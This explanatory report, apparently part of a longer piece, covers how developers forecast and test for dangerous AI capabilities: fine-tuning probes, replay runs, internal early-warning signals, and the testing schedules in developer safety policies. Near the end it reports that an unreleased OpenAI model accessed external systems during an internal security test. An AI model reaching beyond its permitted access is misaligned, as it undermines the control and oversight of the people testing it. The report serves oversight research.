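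Snell and colleagues also tried a task closer to the frontier, a set of difficult programming problems. Meta's largest Llama 2 model, with 70 billion parameters, solved only 0.16% of them. The researchers used fine-tuned versions to predict that the ability would appear at around 325 billion parameters, with a plausible range of 250 to 500 billion. They had no larger model of the same kind to test this prediction on.

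The method is less suited to hacking than to exam questions. It measures how advanced a model is by its pretraining error, but reinforcement learning can greatly improve an ability without lowering that error. Snell and colleagues also warn that fine-tuning may work less well for agents, which must combine many skills. Testing for a dangerous ability this way also creates a model that is better at the dangerous task.

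Later work has extended the approach. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) describes forecasts based on partly trained checkpoints of the same model, and advises on how to split a fixed budget between larger test models and longer training. It also cites statistical forecasts of rare harmful behaviours, such as helping with dangerous chemical synthesis. *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* points out that nobody knows whether fine-tuning speeds up the development of an ability or reveals one the model already has. If the ability is already there, someone who steals the weights could reveal it by fine-tuning them too, and the developer has less time than forecast.

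### The price of replaying a training run

Replay experiments estimate potentiation under the original rewards, whereas fine-tuning probes reward the ability directly. An ability that appears quickly under direct reward may still be unlikely to arise in ordinary training, as with citrate use in *E. coli*. Snell and colleagues deal with this by extrapolating towards no fine-tuning, which works only if the fitted curve holds outside the range they measured.

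Replaying ordinary training would avoid the extrapolation, but it takes a lot of compute. To reliably tell a 30% chance of gaining an ability from a 60% chance, a developer would need about 42 reruns from each of two checkpoints. Even if each rerun covered only the last tenth of training, the 84 reruns would use about as much compute as eight full training runs. Ten reruns without a success would rule out only probabilities above about 26%.

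Chance affects when an ability appears as well as whether it does. *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns* (2026) reports that the same ability appeared at quite different times in Pythia models that differed only in their random starting point. On average, it appeared earlier in larger models. A developer could run replays on small models, which takes less compute, but would then have to assume that the same components matter in the large one.

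### Signals inside the network

If a component forms well before the ability that depends on it, a developer can detect hidden progress toward that ability by watching for the component. *Capability Emergence Can Be Forecast* (Howe, 2026) tested this approach on induction heads, which need a previous-token head to work.

Howe trained 30 small two-layer transformers with the same settings but different random seeds. They became good at continuing repeated patterns after 5,650 to 7,400 training steps. In every run the previous-token head formed first, typically 975 steps before the ability appeared, which is about 15% of the training time needed. When the head formed predicted when the ability would appear, with a rank correlation of 0.98. The overall prediction error predicted the order of the runs equally well, but typically only 50 steps ahead, when the change was already under way.

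A warning system also has to avoid false alarms. To test this, Howe trained 15 networks that could not acquire the ability, either because their training text contained no repetition or because they had only one layer. None of them set off the alarm. Howe then designed an artificial language in which knowing the previous token was useful in itself, and trained ten more networks on it without repetition. The previous-token head formed anyway, and all ten networks set off false alarms.

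A precursor that is rewarded for some other reason can therefore be a reliable early sign that an ability has become possible, without being a good predictor that the ability will develop. Training on ordinary text probably rewards previous-token heads in this way, so the artificial language is the more realistic test. Howe removed the false alarms by also requiring a slight improvement in the behaviour itself at the same checkpoint.

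The right combination of signals produced no false alarms in 33 networks that could not acquire the ability. That result is compatible with a true false-alarm rate of up to about 9%. A developer who monitored 100 abilities that were never going to appear could therefore expect up to about nine false alarms, which is tolerable if each one leads to more testing but not if each one halts a training run.

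The timing rule passed two tests on new settings, with 19 of 20 predictions inside the stated interval. But halving the learning rate more than doubled the gap between component and ability. Howe then replaced the fixed gap with a ratio, under which the ability arrives at about 1.19 times the step at which the alarm goes off. This rule was right in all five runs of a further test. The first rule's failure shows that changes to a training recipe can invalidate an alarm, and frontier developers change their recipes often.

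There is less evidence from larger models. Howe checked public checkpoints from three model families and found that the previous-token head formed before the ability in each. In one case, the head was present after a billion tokens but the ability was not, and the next checkpoint Howe used was at 21 billion. These models had already finished training, so Howe confirmed the order but did not test a forecast.

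No published result shows an internal signal predicting a new dangerous ability in a frontier model before the ability appeared. In 2025, *A Review of Developmental Interpretability in Large Language Models* described early warning as something future research might provide. *Understanding AI from the Inside*, published in November 2026, is more positive about early warning, but only for cases where a mechanism forms before the behaviour it supports. Nobody has identified such a mechanism for hacking, and Howe says the same is true of most capabilities of concern. Howe adds that frontier developers train each model only once and have no comparison runs in which the ability was blocked.

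### When developers have to test

Tests cannot give warning of a capability if they are run too late. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), which Anthropic still listed as current on 2 December 2026, sets capability thresholds at which the company plans stronger safeguards. It gives no numerical safety margin and says Anthropic cannot yet specify in detail which tests will show that a model has passed a threshold. Instead, the company has to argue in regular risk reports that its models are safe enough. Under version 3.0, these reports were due every three to six months, according to thezvi's *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*. An earlier version of the policy let the company deploy a model under its existing safeguards if the model's abilities were "sufficiently far away" from the next threshold.

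The current policy builds in a margin differently for AI research. The threshold applies if Anthropic observes or expects a doubling in the speed of AI progress, and automated research is plausibly a substantial cause. Doubling means making two years' progress in one, so if computing power and algorithms together normally gave a ninefold improvement in a year, the doubled rate would give an 81-fold improvement (9 × 9).

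*Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) quotes a company filing of 10 November, in which Anthropic stated that it had met the threshold on the basis of expected future models and its overall rate of progress. A day earlier, Anthropic had judged that its newest released model did not meet the threshold, though it called this assessment uncertain. A threshold that depends on forecasts can therefore take effect before a test shows the ability, but only if the company acts on its forecast.

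OpenAI relies more on reviews at fixed stages. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) says a model needs a review before it moves from research to staff use, and another before release. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, which covers its legal duties, allows risk assessment at any point in a model's life, including development. Blockport's *OpenAI releases Frontier Governance Framework for enterprises* reports that OpenAI must reconsider its EU safety reports on its most capable models at least every six months, and revise them if further training changes what a model can do.

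That six-month rule comes from the EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI (2025), a voluntary way for companies to comply with the AI Act. The code also calls for lighter tests at points the developer sets in advance, such as an amount of computing power or a stage of development. It requires a safety margin to allow for later improvements and for tests that understate a model's abilities, but lets the developer choose its size.

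In its original *Frontier Safety Framework* (2024), Google DeepMind aimed to test its models after every sixfold increase in effective compute (computing power adjusted for better algorithms) and after every three months of progress in fine-tuning. The February 2025 revision relies on alert thresholds, which should flag a model that could reach a dangerous level before the next round of tests.

### How far a model can move between tests

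A margin is large enough only if a model can't cross it before the next test. Suppose that the length of task a model can handle doubles every $d$ months, that the next test is $t$ months away, and that the next model arrives $j$ months ahead of the trend. Task length then grows by a factor of

$$2^{(t+j)/d}$$

If the dangerous level is $M$ times the current one, the longest safe interval between tests is $t = d \log_2 M - j$, where $d$ is the doubling time and $j$ is the jump. The table uses AISI's two estimates of $d$ for security tasks and sets $j$ to seven months, Epoch AI's central estimate for Mythos Preview.

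| Doubling time | Growth in six months | The same with a seven-month jump | Longest safe interval for a fourfold margin | The same with a seven-month jump |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 months | 1.7-fold | 3.1-fold | 16 months | 9 months |
| 4.7 months | 2.4-fold | 6.8-fold | 9.4 months | 2.4 months |

A fourfold margin and a test every six months would be enough on the slower trend even if a model jumped ahead, but on the faster trend they would be enough only without the jump. Epoch AI's 90% interval for the jump extends to 13 months, and a jump of that size would raise six months' growth on the faster trend to about 16-fold. This calculation is rough because Epoch AI measured the jump on a different set of tests with its own trend.

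The trend may be speeding up. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*, which drew on internal data, estimates that Anthropic's models are improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they did between March 2024 and October 2025. METR attributes most of the difference to AI helping with the research. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, so outsiders can't check the estimate closely.

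If the estimate also held for security tasks, a doubling time of 8 months would become 4, and growth over six months would rise from 1.7-fold to 2.8-fold. Halving the 4.7-month figure as well would be wrong, because that estimate is more recent and may already include part of the acceleration. When capabilities grow twice as fast, a developer has to test twice as often to keep the same margin.

### Whether present tests are enough

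Mythos Preview is the best evidence that companies can detect a dangerous capability before general release. Anthropic discovered the model's hacking ability before that point and restricted access to it, and outside testers confirmed the improvement within weeks. On AI research, METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from its models as of mid-July was low. Companies can also hold models back. *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (Eadicicco, 2026) reports that Anthropic has paused the general release of new advanced models so that its safety measures can keep up.

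METR was less favourable about the warning system itself, and thought it plausible that the July models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. In May, METR (2026) had concluded that Anthropic's February report did not adequately support its conclusion about automated research, partly because the report relied on a small staff survey and did not account for the chance of substantial acceleration before AI could do all of the research. In both cases, METR questioned whether the evidence would have revealed a crossing, which is a separate matter from whether the models were dangerous.

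Sudden jumps in capability also weaken an argument that developers use in place of tests. Anthropic's *Alignment Risk Update* (2026) argues that Mythos Preview is unlikely to have dangerous goals partly because earlier, similar models showed no sign of them. The company gave this argument less weight than before because the capability gap between Opus 4.6 and Mythos Preview was larger than the gap between previous releases. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, also lists sudden change with scale among the limitations of its risk assessment.

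The most serious weakness is that a model can cause harm before release. Staff at Anthropic used Mythos Preview widely before any outside customer had access. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a model built for long tasks that failed during limited internal use in ways the company's existing tests had missed. OpenAI paused access and used the failures to design new tests. This is a reasonable way to improve a test suite, but it happened only after staff had run into the failures.

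Before a model's public release, current tests have a fair chance of detecting abilities that companies already measure. They are much less reliable for abilities that nobody measures and for risks that begin inside the company. OpenAI reviews models before its staff use them, which addresses part of the internal risk. However, eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026) reports that an unreleased OpenAI model accessed external systems during an internal security test. Such a review would have come too late to prevent this, because the model was still being tested.
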